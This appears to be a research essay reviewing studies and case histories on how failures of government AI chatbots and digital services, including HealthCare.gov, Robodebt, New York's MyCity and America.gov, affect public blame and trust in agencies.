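People sometimes judge AI less harshly than a person for the same bad result. Earlier studies that Longoni and colleagues review found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and more forgiving of a company when an algorithm had caused the harm. Their own work examines what people infer about other algorithms after one fails, since someone can forgive an algorithm and still not want to use another.

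Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, explain how people can judge an AI's failure both more harshly and more leniently than a human expert's. They expect machines to perform consistently, so a bad result from a machine disappoints them more than one from a human expert. They also think that a machine has less control over the outcome, so they blame it less. The disappointment works like negative disconfirmation in the expectancy-disconfirmation model, except that the high expectation comes from people's ideas about machines, and the agency may have said nothing to create it.

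In their first experiment, 541 American adults read either about a patient who died two weeks after brain surgery or about losing a lawsuit over life savings. The surgeon or jury was human in one version and an "AI Robot" in the other. Participants rated the fairness of the treatment or verdict from 1 to 5. Both beliefs had the predicted effects, but the harsh one had the larger effect, and the average fairness rating was lower for AI (2.28) than for humans (2.72).

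These were bad outcomes without a clear mistake. A competent surgeon can lose a patient, and a sound jury can find against a plaintiff, so it was reasonable to ask how much control anyone had. A chatbot that misstates a benefit rule has made a clear mistake, so people would probably be less willing to excuse it as outside anyone's control, at least when judging those who chose the chatbot.

*Public Opinion on Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Coloumbe, 2026) reports a preregistered Canadian survey experiment with 8,000 respondents, in which either public servants or an AI system made errors. Respondents reacted strongly and negatively to the AI system's errors. They were indifferent to whether the errors were false positives, such as accusing an honest claimant of fraud, or false negatives, such as failing to detect fraud.

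That indifference is surprising, since falsely accusing someone of fraud does very different harm from missing a fraud. It suggests that an agency could not gain much public tolerance by adjusting a fraud system to make fewer accusations and miss more fraud, even if that were fairer. The study measured how people evaluated public services, which is closer to satisfaction than to institutional trust.

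Tolerance may also depend on what people have in mind when they hear about an error. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries about discrimination in recruitment. Those who first considered that human recruiters might discriminate became less concerned about discrimination by AI. An agency might hope for the same effect by publishing its staff's error rate next to its chatbot's. But the participants who read that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong still expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, so a general figure for past errors may not be enough.

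### Whether officials escape the blame

People who think a machine has little control over the result may look for someone else to hold responsible. Manoli and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them. In government, the agency would be in the firm's position. Critics of automation have feared the opposite, that officials could use an algorithm to escape blame for their own decisions.

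Two survey experiments had different results on whether people hold public bodies less responsible for an AI's failure than for a person's. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination in a public service. Participants held public bodies just as responsible when an algorithm had discriminated as when a person had. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, asked 1,098 people in China about administrative errors. Respondents blamed the authorities less when AI had made the error or only assisted with the decision.

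The studies differ in country and in the kind of failure, and either could explain why they disagree. People may think a public body must prevent discrimination whatever tools it uses, but put a processing error down to bad luck with a computer. In the Netherlands, a benefits algorithm had already contributed to a national scandal, which may have taught the Dutch respondents to look at who runs an algorithm. Tao and colleagues also found that blame increased when respondents learned how deserving the victims were. News stories often include such details, as the one about Tammy Dobbs did, so real failures may bring more blame than a bare scenario does.

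People may blame an agency less for an AI failure without trusting it more, because blame concerns who caused a past error and trust concerns what the agency will do next. For example, a citizen who thinks nobody in a benefits office could have foreseen its chatbot's mistake may blame the office less but worry more about its next AI system, because the staff evidently cannot foresee such mistakes.

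In the Dutch experiment, Alon-Barkat and colleagues also found that people assigned more responsibility to a public body that had developed the algorithm in-house than to one that had obtained it from outside. Officials who want to limit their share of the blame therefore have a reason to buy systems rather than build them. But if many agencies buy from the same supplier, their systems will be alike, and none of them could honestly reassure the public that its own system is different from the one that failed.

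## When dissatisfaction with a service becomes distrust of government

A claimant who has to repay money because a chatbot gave her a wrong answer will be dissatisfied with the chatbot. She may still trust the benefits office to pay her correctly, or she may have distrusted the government for years before it introduced the chatbot. The expectancy-disconfirmation model explains satisfaction but not trust, so predicting a loss of trust in institutions also requires a theory of where that trust comes from.

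### A running tally or a prior disposition

In one theory, trust is a running tally of people's experiences with government, rising after good encounters and falling after bad ones. Chen, Kombo and colleagues adopt this view in *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, taking the phrase "running tally" from the political scientist Marc Hetherington. Governments rely on the same idea when they improve services in the hope of regaining trust.

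Van de Walle and Bouckaert, in *Public service performance and trust in government*, doubt that the micro-performance theory, in which better services lead to more trust in government, holds in general. People may instead already distrust government and rate its services badly for that reason. They cite a Belgian politician who met an old man in Antwerp beside a square that had just been renovated, along with its social housing. The man complained at length and concluded that the government never did anything for people like him.

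The two accounts predict different results when a government AI system fails. If trust is a tally, a failure should lower it among most people who hear the news, and repairing the system should restore some of it. If trust is a disposition, people who already distrusted the agency will see the error as typical, and few of them will notice the repair. People who trusted the agency will excuse the error.

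Adults' trust in politics usually changes slowly, while young people's changes more. That seems to favour the view that trust is a disposition, but the same pattern could appear if trust were a running tally, such as an average of all past encounters. One bad experience would then make up a fifth of the average for someone with four earlier encounters, and a hundredth for someone with 99.

### Why a correlation fits both accounts

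If a survey finds a correlation of 0.4 between satisfaction with a service and trust in government, there are at least three possible explanations. Satisfaction may raise trust, by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of satisfaction. Trust may raise satisfaction by the same amount. Or a general attitude to government may shape both answers, with a correlation of about 0.63 with each (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.4). An agency that made its users one standard deviation more satisfied would gain 0.4 standard deviations of trust in the first case and none in the other two. A larger survey would estimate the correlation more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

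Kampen, Van de Walle and Bouckaert (2006), in *Assessing the relation between satisfaction with public service delivery and trust*, argue that analysts must therefore control for people's predisposition towards government. To take invented figures again, suppose predisposition has a correlation of 0.6 with both satisfaction and trust. The correlation that remains after controlling for it is:

(0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.04 / 0.64 ≈ 0.06

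Controlling for the predisposition removes almost all of the original link between dissatisfaction and distrust. This can overcorrect, because if bad services helped to create the predisposition, controlling for it also removes part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure.

### What panels and experiments add

In a panel survey, the same people answer questions more than once, so analysts can check which attitude changes first. In *Downbound Spiral?*, Haugsgjerd and Kumlin (2019) surveyed 5,420 Norwegian adults in 2014 and reached 2,847 of them again in 2015, after a fall in oil prices had alarmed Norwegians. They measured trust in parliament and political parties, and satisfaction with 13 public services.

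Comparing each person with herself a year earlier removes the influence of anything permanent, such as personality. In that comparison, people who became more satisfied with services also became more trusting. A second analysis used people's answers in 2014 to predict how their answers would change by 2015. People who began dissatisfied with services lost trust, and people who began with little trust became more dissatisfied with services. The results therefore give some support both to the view that dissatisfaction reduces trust and to the view that distrust increases dissatisfaction.

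Haugsgjerd and Kumlin describe a "downbound spiral" in which dissatisfaction and distrust reinforce each other, but after a single failure the spiral may soon fade. Suppose each point lost on one measure lowers the other by 0.2 points a year later. A ten-point fall in satisfaction would then lower trust by 2 points, which would lower satisfaction by another 0.4 and then trust by another 0.08. The researchers also expect the process to weaken unless something restarts it. They think a downward spiral is more likely than an upward one, because people hear more bad news than good about the welfare state and probably react more strongly to the bad news.

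Nearly half of the Norwegian respondents dropped out before the second survey, and surveying the same people twice cannot rule out every other cause that changed over the year. It is still better than a single survey, which tends to exaggerate the link between satisfaction and trust. De Blok, van der Brug and van der Meer (2022), in *Policy area satisfaction, perceptions of responsibility, and political trust*, compared differences between people with changes within the same person and concluded that earlier research had been too optimistic because it relied on differences between people. They also found that the link between policy evaluations and trust depends on whether people hold the government responsible. A citizen who blames a software company for a chatbot's error could be as dissatisfied as a neighbour who blames the agency, but lose less trust in it.

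*Public Service Experiences* (Gillissen, Goubin and de Blok, 2026) reports an experiment on local councils that were moving services online, with 5,331 participants from eight European countries. Some participants read comments from two anonymous residents, one about the outcome and one about the process, and each comment was either favourable or unfavourable. Participants then said whether the council generally makes the right decisions (the measure of trust) and whether it fails to act in residents' best interest (the measure of distrust). The table gives the differences from a control group, whose average was 3.63 for evaluation, 3.21 for trust and 3.07 for distrust.

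| Residents' comments | Evaluation | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, bad process | −0.70 | −0.15 | +0.11 |
| Bad outcome, good process | −0.22 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Good outcome, bad process | −0.11 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Good outcome, good process | +0.11 | +0.01 | −0.03 |

All four combinations changed people's evaluations, but only a bad outcome together with a bad process significantly changed trust or distrust. In that group, trust fell by about a fifth as much as evaluation. Milder disappointments may also lower trust, but by too little for the experiment to detect reliably. At the same rate of one fifth, the fall in evaluation in the second row would lower trust by only 0.05, which the experiment could easily have missed with a standard error of 0.04.

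Much like newspaper readers, these participants learned of other people's experiences and had none of their own. The police study by Longoni and colleagues also measured trust, but in a different department from the one whose algorithm had failed.

### Competence, honesty and goodwill

Trust in an agency includes beliefs about its competence, honesty and goodwill towards the public. A poor result is mainly evidence about competence, while a false claim may be evidence about honesty.

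Suppose a citizen is 80% confident that her benefits office is competent and 80% confident that it is honest. Its chatbot then makes a serious public error, which is three times as likely at an incompetent office as at a competent one. Her confidence that the office is competent falls to 57%. If honest and dishonest offices make such errors equally often, her confidence that it is honest stays at 80%.

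Now suppose she learns that the office had said its chatbot could answer any question. Honest offices sometimes make claims that turn out to be false, so a dishonest office is perhaps only twice as likely to have done so. Her estimate that the office is honest falls to 67%. If an auditor then reveals that the office's own tests had contradicted the claim, the combined ratio might be fifteen to one, and her estimate would fall to 21%. On these figures, most of the drop comes from learning what officials knew.

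Goodwill could suffer even if an agency is candid. A citizen who reads that an office released a chatbot it knew was wrong one time in ten may believe the admission and still conclude that the office does not care about the claimants it misleads.

No published experiment on government AI appears to have tested whether poor results damage trust in an agency's competence while false claims damage trust in its honesty, so this remains a hypothesis. Researchers disagree about whether people judge these qualities separately. Grimmelikhuijsen (2009), in *Does transparent government agencies strengthen trust?*, measured perceptions of an agency's competence, benevolence and honesty separately. Chen and colleagues used a single question because the three had correlated strongly in earlier surveys, and an experiment that tried to influence them separately suggested that people make one overall judgement.

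A strong correlation is not decisive by itself. Height and weight are correlated, but a diet changes only weight. The experiment that Chen and colleagues cite is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. In the council experiment, the worst comments had similar effects on responses to the statement about right decisions, which is closest to competence, and the one about residents' interest, which is closest to goodwill.

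Gillissen and colleagues found contrary evidence in a survey of more than 11,000 people. Those who were satisfied with the outcome of a service had higher trust in politics, but their distrust was no lower. Those who felt the service had treated them fairly had higher trust and lower distrust. The distrust questions included whether most politicians put their own interests before the country's, so a bad result may lower confidence without making people think officials are selfish. However, this was a single survey, and suspicious people may also be quicker to feel unfairly treated.

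The closest evidence on how a broken promise affects institutional trust comes from an election. *Voter Mobilisation and Trust in Electoral Institutions* describes a large randomised experiment with Kenya's Electoral Commission, in which text messages encouraged people to vote. The messages raised turnout but lowered trust in electoral institutions after the election, most of all among people on the losing side and in areas with election violence. The researchers hypothesise that trust fell because the commission had promised a transparent, orderly election and did not deliver one.

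People who received no messages lived through the same election, so the loss of trust was an effect of the messages, not of the election alone. It corresponds to the loss of trust from a broken promise in the two-by-two design. But the messages also brought more people to the polls, where they may have seen more of what went wrong, and the experiment does not separate that effect from disappointment at the promise.

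### Whether bad experiences weigh more than good ones

According to the asymmetry principle, trust is easier to destroy than to create. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that distrust is central to public conflicts over risk and that technological and social changes systematically destroy trust. His research on nuclear energy showed that negative events affected people's reported trust much more than positive ones did.

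Kampen and colleagues found that, after controlling for predisposition, a bad experience with a public agency had a much stronger effect on trust than a good one. They conclude that agencies will gain more by disappointing fewer clients than by pleasing more. The Partnership for Public Service's *Connecting the dots between the customer experience and trust in government* draws a similar conclusion from American polls in 2021 and 2022. For a benefits chatbot, this would mean that sending staff the questions it might get wrong matters more than making good answers friendlier.

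The council experiment is not evidence that dissatisfaction affects trust more than an equal amount of satisfaction does. Only bad comments changed trust, but the comments also had unequal effects on people's evaluations, which fell by 0.70 after the worst comments and rose by 0.11 after the best.

Even without any bias towards bad news, a wrong answer can also change someone's opinion more than a right one does. Under the rule for adaptive expectations, her opinion moves by a fraction k of the gap between what she expected and what happened, with a right answer scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If she expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time, a right answer raises her opinion by 0.1k and a wrong one lowers it by 0.9k. The wrong answer counts nine times as much because it is more surprising. Over a thousand answers, 900 right ones add 90k and 100 wrong ones subtract 90k, so her opinion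 ends up about where it began. A chatbot that performed exactly as she expected would lose her trust only if wrong answers weighed more than nine times as much as right ones.

By the same rule, someone who expects a distrusted agency to succeed only 20% of the time should change their view more after a success (0.8k) than after a failure (0.2k). Under the disposition account, sceptics should instead discount good news. Researchers need to know what people believed before the news to choose between the two accounts.

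Slovic's critics have concentrated on people's prior beliefs. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and, like Slovic, found that bad events affected trust more than good ones. They asked how much of this was due to existing attitudes, since people who dislike a technology may find bad news about it more convincing. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found in two surveys that people's initial trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. If established trust persists after bad news, a well-regarded agency could survive an AI failure that would do lasting harm to a distrusted one.

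### From the agency to the whole government

Surveys of e-government (public services delivered online) are the closest large body of evidence on whether people's opinions of a digital service extend to their government. *Linking citizen satisfaction with e-government and trust in government* (Welch, Hinnant and Moon, 2005) analysed an American survey and found that people who were more satisfied with e-government trusted government more. Respondents were generally satisfied with the information on government websites but less satisfied with transactions and interactive features. A chatbot that answers personal questions is closer to the interactive features than to the information pages.

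Morgeson, VanAmburg and Mithas (2011), in *Misplaced Trust?*, studied 787 people who had used US federal services. Their results suggest that e-government may raise users' confidence in the future performance of the agency they dealt with. It did not make them more satisfied with the encounter, and it was not correlated with trust in the federal government as a whole.

The two studies are compatible because Welch and colleagues asked whether people who like online services trust government more, while Morgeson and colleagues asked whether people who use them do. Someone can renew a licence online because it is convenient, whatever she thinks of the federal government. Both studies used surveys from a single point in time, so the positive link in the first may reflect a general attitude to government. *The effects of E-government on trust and confidence in government* (2006) reports a third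 American survey, in which trust was related to the use of local government websites.

People's opinions of an agency may not affect their opinions of government, partly because they do not think of the agency as part of the government. Van de Walle and Bouckaert cite a British survey in which 55% of people named local councils as a public service and only 13% spontaneously named central government. They also note that parents often praise their own child's school but remain sceptical about the education system.

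In the United States, trust in agencies is now much higher than trust in the national government. The Detroit News' *3 ways to rebuild Americans' trust in government* (2025) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 17% of Americans trust Washington to do what is right at least most of the time. In 1964 it was 77%. Yet when agencies surveyed users of 49 federal services, most respondents trusted the relevant agency to meet public needs in 27 cases, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Building Trust in Government Pt. 2*. Users are not a cross-section of the public, but many of them must distrust the federal government and still trust the agency that served them.

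National trust in government is 17%, so one failed chatbot could not lower it very far. It could do more damage to an agency that most of its users still trust. Low national trust also does not stop people from dealing with government. In a poll reported in Partnership for Public Service's *Practical trust*, 23% of people trusted the federal government, and many of those who distrusted it were still willing to follow its guidance.

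### A new online portal in Kenya

The Kenyan study by Chen, Kombo and colleagues tested how announcing a digital service affects trust before anyone has used it. The service was My County Hub, a portal where residents can pay for parking, permits and land rates, which was not advertised as using AI. Kenyan counties were developing it with Safaricom, the country's largest telecommunications company, which people in the study trusted more than their county government.

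In early 2024, 11,290 people in and around Nairobi read a short description of the portal, which randomly credited it to the county government, to Safaricom or to a partnership between them. Average trust in the county government, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 3.15 to 3.23 after they read it, and it rose in all three groups. Everyone in the study read about the portal, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same question twice within a few minutes.

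The comparison between the three versions is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to read one of them. People who read about the partnership trusted the county no more than people who read about the county alone, although Chen and colleagues had expected some of Safaricom's good reputation to transfer to the county. Crediting Safaricom alone made people slightly more willing to use the portal, by 0.05 points on another four-point scale, and 5 percentage points more likely to ask for further information. It also left trust in the county 0.02 points lower than crediting the county did, but this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier trust. Since trust had risen by about 0.08 points overall, people who read the Safaricom version still trusted the county slightly more than they had before.

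The average effect was small, but it varied with people's prior trust, as the disposition account predicts. Among the 9,198 people who already trusted both the county and Safaricom, crediting Safaricom made no difference to trust in the county. It lowered that trust by 0.15 points among the 1,330 who had trusted Safaricom but not the county, and by 0.28 points among the 474 who had trusted neither. Chen and colleagues suggest a substitution effect, in which people see the company doing the government's job and wonder what the government is for.

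More than 90% of the Kenyan participants were under 35, 70% were men, and they were unusually trusting, so they were not typical Kenyans. The study also measured trust only minutes after the news. Still, governments often buy AI systems from well-known companies and have to decide how prominently to name them. In the Dutch experiment on discrimination, people held a public body less responsible for an algorithm obtained from outside, so an agency that names its supplier may escape some blame if the system fails. The Kenyan results suggest that it would also lose some credit if the system works, mostly among people who already distrust it.

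## Launches that were oversold or failed in public

Experiments can isolate the effect of a promise, but their participants usually read about an invented service and lose nothing when it fails. Real launches affect people for months or years, but nobody assigns the promises and failures at random, so a change in opinion after a launch may have other causes.

Five launches in the United States and Australia differ in how much officials promised and in what went wrong. Only New York's MyCity chatbot and the federal America.gov chatbot used what is now usually meant by AI. HealthCare.gov and Australia's online census were websites, and Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a simple calculation. The older cases are useful because pollsters and official inquiries have had years to record what followed.

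### HealthCare.gov

On 1 October 2013 the US government opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people in 36 states could compare and buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. President Barack Obama had told the public that using it would be like buying a plane ticket or a television online. Most early visitors could not get through. Notes from officials' meetings, which a congressional committee later released, recorded six completed enrolments by the next morning.

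In the first month, 26,794 people chose a plan through HealthCare.gov. Including the states that ran their own websites, the total was 106,185, about a fifth of the 494,620 that officials had forecast in an internal memo.

The comparison with online shopping was an overpromise. McKinsey consultants had warned senior officials that spring that the project was at risk. The Washington Post reported that the site had locked up in a test days before launch, with only a few hundred simulated users. The health department's inspector general concluded in 2016 that the project had lacked clear leadership and that officials had failed to see how serious its problems were. Obama said that nobody had told him directly that the site would not work, which may count in favour of his honesty but not the government's, because other officials knew.

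A team of engineers then repaired the site, and on 1 December officials reported that it worked for the vast majority of users. By mid-April 2014 about 8 million people had chosen a plan, about 5.4 million of them through HealthCare.gov. The Congressional Budget Office had forecast 7 million before the launch.

Use therefore recovered within seven months, but enrolment is a poor measure of trust. The law set a fine for going without insurance, although it exempted many people. It also subsidised most people who bought a plan, and in the 36 states the subsidy was available only through the federal marketplace. Someone could easily enrol while thinking less of the government than before. Nobody can know how many people would have enrolled if the site had worked from the start.

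Opinion polls taken at the time followed a similar course.

| Measure | Earlier | Low point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of the Affordable Care Act (Kaiser Family Foundation) | 38% (October 2013) | 33% (November 2013) | 38% (March 2014) |
| Trust in the government in Washington (Pew Research Center) | 26% (January 2013) | 19% (October 2013) | 24% (February 2014) |

Neither question was about the website or the agency that ran it. The budget dispute that shut down much of the federal government from 1 to 16 October is also an obvious alternative explanation for the seven-point fall in trust, since Pew was interviewing people during the shutdown. The poll on the health law is more relevant, but its five-point fall had disappeared by March.

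The fall in November has another possible explanation. Obama had repeatedly promised that people who liked their health plan could keep it. That autumn insurers sent cancellation letters to millions of customers whose plans did not meet the new law's standards, and on 7 November Obama apologised. A Quinnipiac University poll released a few days later found that 52% of voters thought Obama was not honest and trustworthy, the first time a majority had said so in its polling.

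If poor results damage an agency's reputation for competence and false claims damage its reputation for honesty, the broken website should have made people doubt its competence and the cancelled plans its honesty. The Quinnipiac result is consistent with that. But the website and the letters were in the news during the same weeks, and opponents of the law used both against it, so the polls cannot separate their effects.

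### Australia's online census

The Australian Bureau of Statistics ran the 2016 census mainly online. In the days before census night, 9 August, the bureau assured the public that the online form could take a million submissions an hour, twice what it expected to need. It also promised that people's information would be safe. Many Australians doubted this because the bureau had decided to keep names and addresses for up to four years instead of destroying them after eighteen months, and several senators said they would not give their names.

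The online form for Australia's 2016 census went offline on census night and stayed offline for more than 40 hours. A review by Alastair MacGibbon, the prime minister's cybersecurity adviser, found that attackers had sent the site small bursts of junk traffic, a measure to block traffic from abroad had failed, and a router had not restarted properly. Staff then misread an alarm as a sign that data was leaving the system, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics shut the form to protect the data.

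The bureau had tested how many forms the site could take, and its assurance about capacity referred to that number. But the public would naturally take the assurance to mean that the site would work, which was more than the tests supported, since they gave little evidence of how the site would cope with an attack. The public saw that promise broken, and a few months later Australia's privacy commissioner found that the promise about safety had been kept, as nobody had obtained personal information.

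In the end 95.1% of occupied households responded, compared with 96.5% in 2011. An independent panel judged the results to be of similar quality to earlier censuses. The outage may explain some of the fall in responses, but so may the row over names and the bureau's decision to post login codes to most households instead of having collectors deliver forms by hand. In 2021, when most people again answered online, the response rate was 96.1%.

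Responding to the census is compulsory in Australia, so response rates measure compliance more than trust. The surveys of public trust that the bureau has commissioned about every five years are a better measure. More than eight in ten people with an opinion trusted the bureau in 2015, and the share was no lower in 2020.

These surveys, one before the failure and one after, asked about trust in the institution itself, which is rare. But they were five years apart, so if trust fell sharply in August 2016 and recovered by 2018, the 2020 survey would have missed it. Confidence in public institutions also rose in Australia during the first year of the pandemic, which could have hidden some remaining damage. The results rule out a large and lasting loss of trust but not a short one.

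### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned every fortnight.

Suppose a casual worker earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. The annual total of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would calculate that the worker had hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits and send a letter asking for an explanation. Anyone who could not produce old payslips would then owe a debt. Automation let the government send about 20,000 such letters a week, whereas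 staff had previously sent about 20,000 a year.

Ministers made their promises mainly to taxpayers, not to the people who would receive these letters. The 2015 budget counted on savings of well over a billion dollars. In December 2016 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, warned on television that people with debts would have to repay them and might go to prison. Recipients had little reason to feel that the scheme had fallen short of what they were promised, because nobody had presented it to them as a service.

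Officials overstated the scheme's legal basis, but mostly inside government. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. Ministers approved the scheme without it.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it announced refunds and settled a class action. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission's 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Relatives told the commission about family members who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

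Surveys do not show a loss of trust on the scale of this harm. In the Australian Election Study, a national survey after each federal election, 26% of respondents thought people in government could be trusted in 2016, 25% in 2019 and 30% in 2022. The government's regular survey of trust in public services began in 2019, more than two years after the automated letters started, so it has no figure from before the scheme.

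National polls are poorly suited to measuring Robodebt's effect on trust. The 433,000 people were about 2.3% of Australian adults. Even if 26% of them had trusted the government in 2016 and all of those had stopped, the national figure would have fallen by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. A poll would show a large effect only if the news also reduced trust among people who had received no letter. Between 2016 and 2019, either few of them lost trust this way or other events offset the loss, and most of the worst findings came out after the 2019 survey. A survey of welfare recipients before and after the letters would have been far more informative.

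### MyCity

In 2022 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, announced a website called MyCity as a "one-stop shop" for the city's services. In autumn 2023 his administration added a chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to tell business owners about the city's rules. The city presented it as a test version that would draw on official web pages. This was a moderate promise for a chatbot, though Adams had promised much more for MyCity as a whole.

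In 2024 reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, found that New York City's AI chatbot gave advice that would have led businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists some of the errors. The chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with federal rent vouchers, and told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

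Mayor Adams admitted that the chatbot had problems but argued that it needed real-world use to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). He made his largest promise after the errors were public, saying that the city would fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal advice, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions that the chatbot would take.

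The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) records that the technology office widened the chatbot's scope again in March 2025, from business rules to city services in general. In December 2025 the city's auditors found that the chatbot was still in testing and still gave inaccurate or inconsistent answers. By 4 February 2026, 22 months after the first reports, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended".

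The auditors and the city's technology office also disagreed about what the city had promised. The office said the auditors had misread the idea of a one-stop shop and that MyCity was never meant to replace individual agencies' websites. The auditors replied that Adams had told New Yorkers in the March 2023 launch video that they could search for services, apply for them and track applications in one place. After four years and more than $100 million, most of the portal sent people to existing websites.

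An agency can interpret its slogan narrowly afterward, but residents will remember what it sounded like. The same ambiguity makes it hard to rank launches by the size of their promises. Under the technology office's interpretation, MyCity's promise was modest and partly kept, while under the auditors' interpretation it was large and broken.

The available figures cover use and cost. Families and city staff submitted 140,760 childcare applications through MyCity between its launch and October 2025, and 46% were from people who did not qualify. The auditors suggested that this share was high partly because of the lack of basic checks on income and children's ages. The application figures don't measure trust in the chatbot, which had no part in the applications. The auditors set out to test whether MyCity made services simpler and let the city track its agencies' performance, not whether New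 Yorkers trusted it.

Polls about Mayor Adams would not show the chatbot's effect on opinion of him, because much larger events were in the news. In December 2023, months before the first report on the chatbot, a Quinnipiac poll put his approval at 28%, the lowest for any mayor since Quinnipiac began polling New Yorkers in 1996. The news at the time included the arrival of many migrants, budget cuts and a federal investigation into his campaign. Federal prosecutors charged Adams with bribery in 2024, although a judge later dismissed the case at the government's request.

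Even the chatbot's removal is ambiguous evidence. Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams in January 2026, called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while trying to close a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at about half a million dollars, which is less than 1% of what the city had spent on MyCity. Closing it could save little, but it was a convenient example of a predecessor's waste. A spokesperson said that a member of Mamdani's transition team had found the chatbot by reading the newsrooms' reports. So the public failure did contribute to the closure, though perhaps only because a new mayor had a reason to act on it.

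The errors also worried people in other cities. In Fortune (2024), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said other cities should take New York's experience as a warning. Ted Ross, the chief information officer of Los Angeles, said that his city's chatbots did not use large language models and that staff closely curated their content. Statements of this kind reduced the spread of distrust in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, where people expected fewer errors from a second algorithm after reading that it had little in common with the one that failed.

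### America.gov

President Donald Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. The site answers questions in plain language, using information from about 29,000 government websites, and links to the official pages behind each answer. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House design team built the site and that the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, runs it. The site uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok language models.

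The promises made for America.gov were very large. Trump called the site a "reinvention" of government, and New Vision's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026) reports that he said it would make getting what people needed "dramatically easier, faster, and more convenient". *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a White House press release that told Americans they could already "ask any question" and get an up-to-date answer.

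The site's own pages were more modest, warning that it would not provide information about campaigns or parties and promising applications and renewals only for 2027. When Scribner tried one of the site's suggested questions, about investing in a child's future, the chatbot replied that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, and then described some common methods. The government had in effect oversold the site in speeches and disclosed its limits in the small print on the same day. By the government's own account of the site, the claim about "any question" was an overpromise when it appeared.

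America.gov ran into trouble because reporters asked it about subjects on which Trump often makes false claims, and it answered from official records. The chatbot told the Associated Press that federal sources did not show fraud on a scale that changed the result of the 2020 election (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the site began to reply that it could not answer "political questions".

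The chatbot's answers then changed several times. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that it answered a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, refused the question that afternoon, and was answering similar ones again by the evening. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at about 9:15 a.m. on Wednesday the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won in 2020, while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had. By late that afternoon it was answering Lotz too.

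It is not clear why the chatbot refused. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that nobody outside the administration knew whether it had changed the settings. The article also reported that the chatbot was still contradicting Trump on inflation on the day of the refusals. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story attributed the refusals to the White House.

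David Nesting, a former technology official at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a borderline political question may get an answer one time and a refusal the next. Gemini and Grok may treat such questions differently. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours, so a refusal given to one person may be repeated to others. Stored answers would explain why a refusal persisted for a while, but not what caused it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads a foundation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that chance might be responsible but said that the system's instructions could also be steering it towards the president's views.

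People will judge these explanations by what they already believe. Suppose the pattern of answers and refusals is twice as likely if officials interfered as if they did not. Someone who thought interference was 60% likely should now think it 75% likely, while someone who thought it was 10% likely should now think it 18% likely. Both have reasoned correctly, but the suspicious person's estimate rises by 15 points and the trusting person's by 8.

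AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,036 US adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. It found that 44% had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Since 2024, that share had risen from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fallen from 72% to 41% among Democrats. About half of all respondents had little or no confidence that information from AI chatbots or AI search results was reliable.

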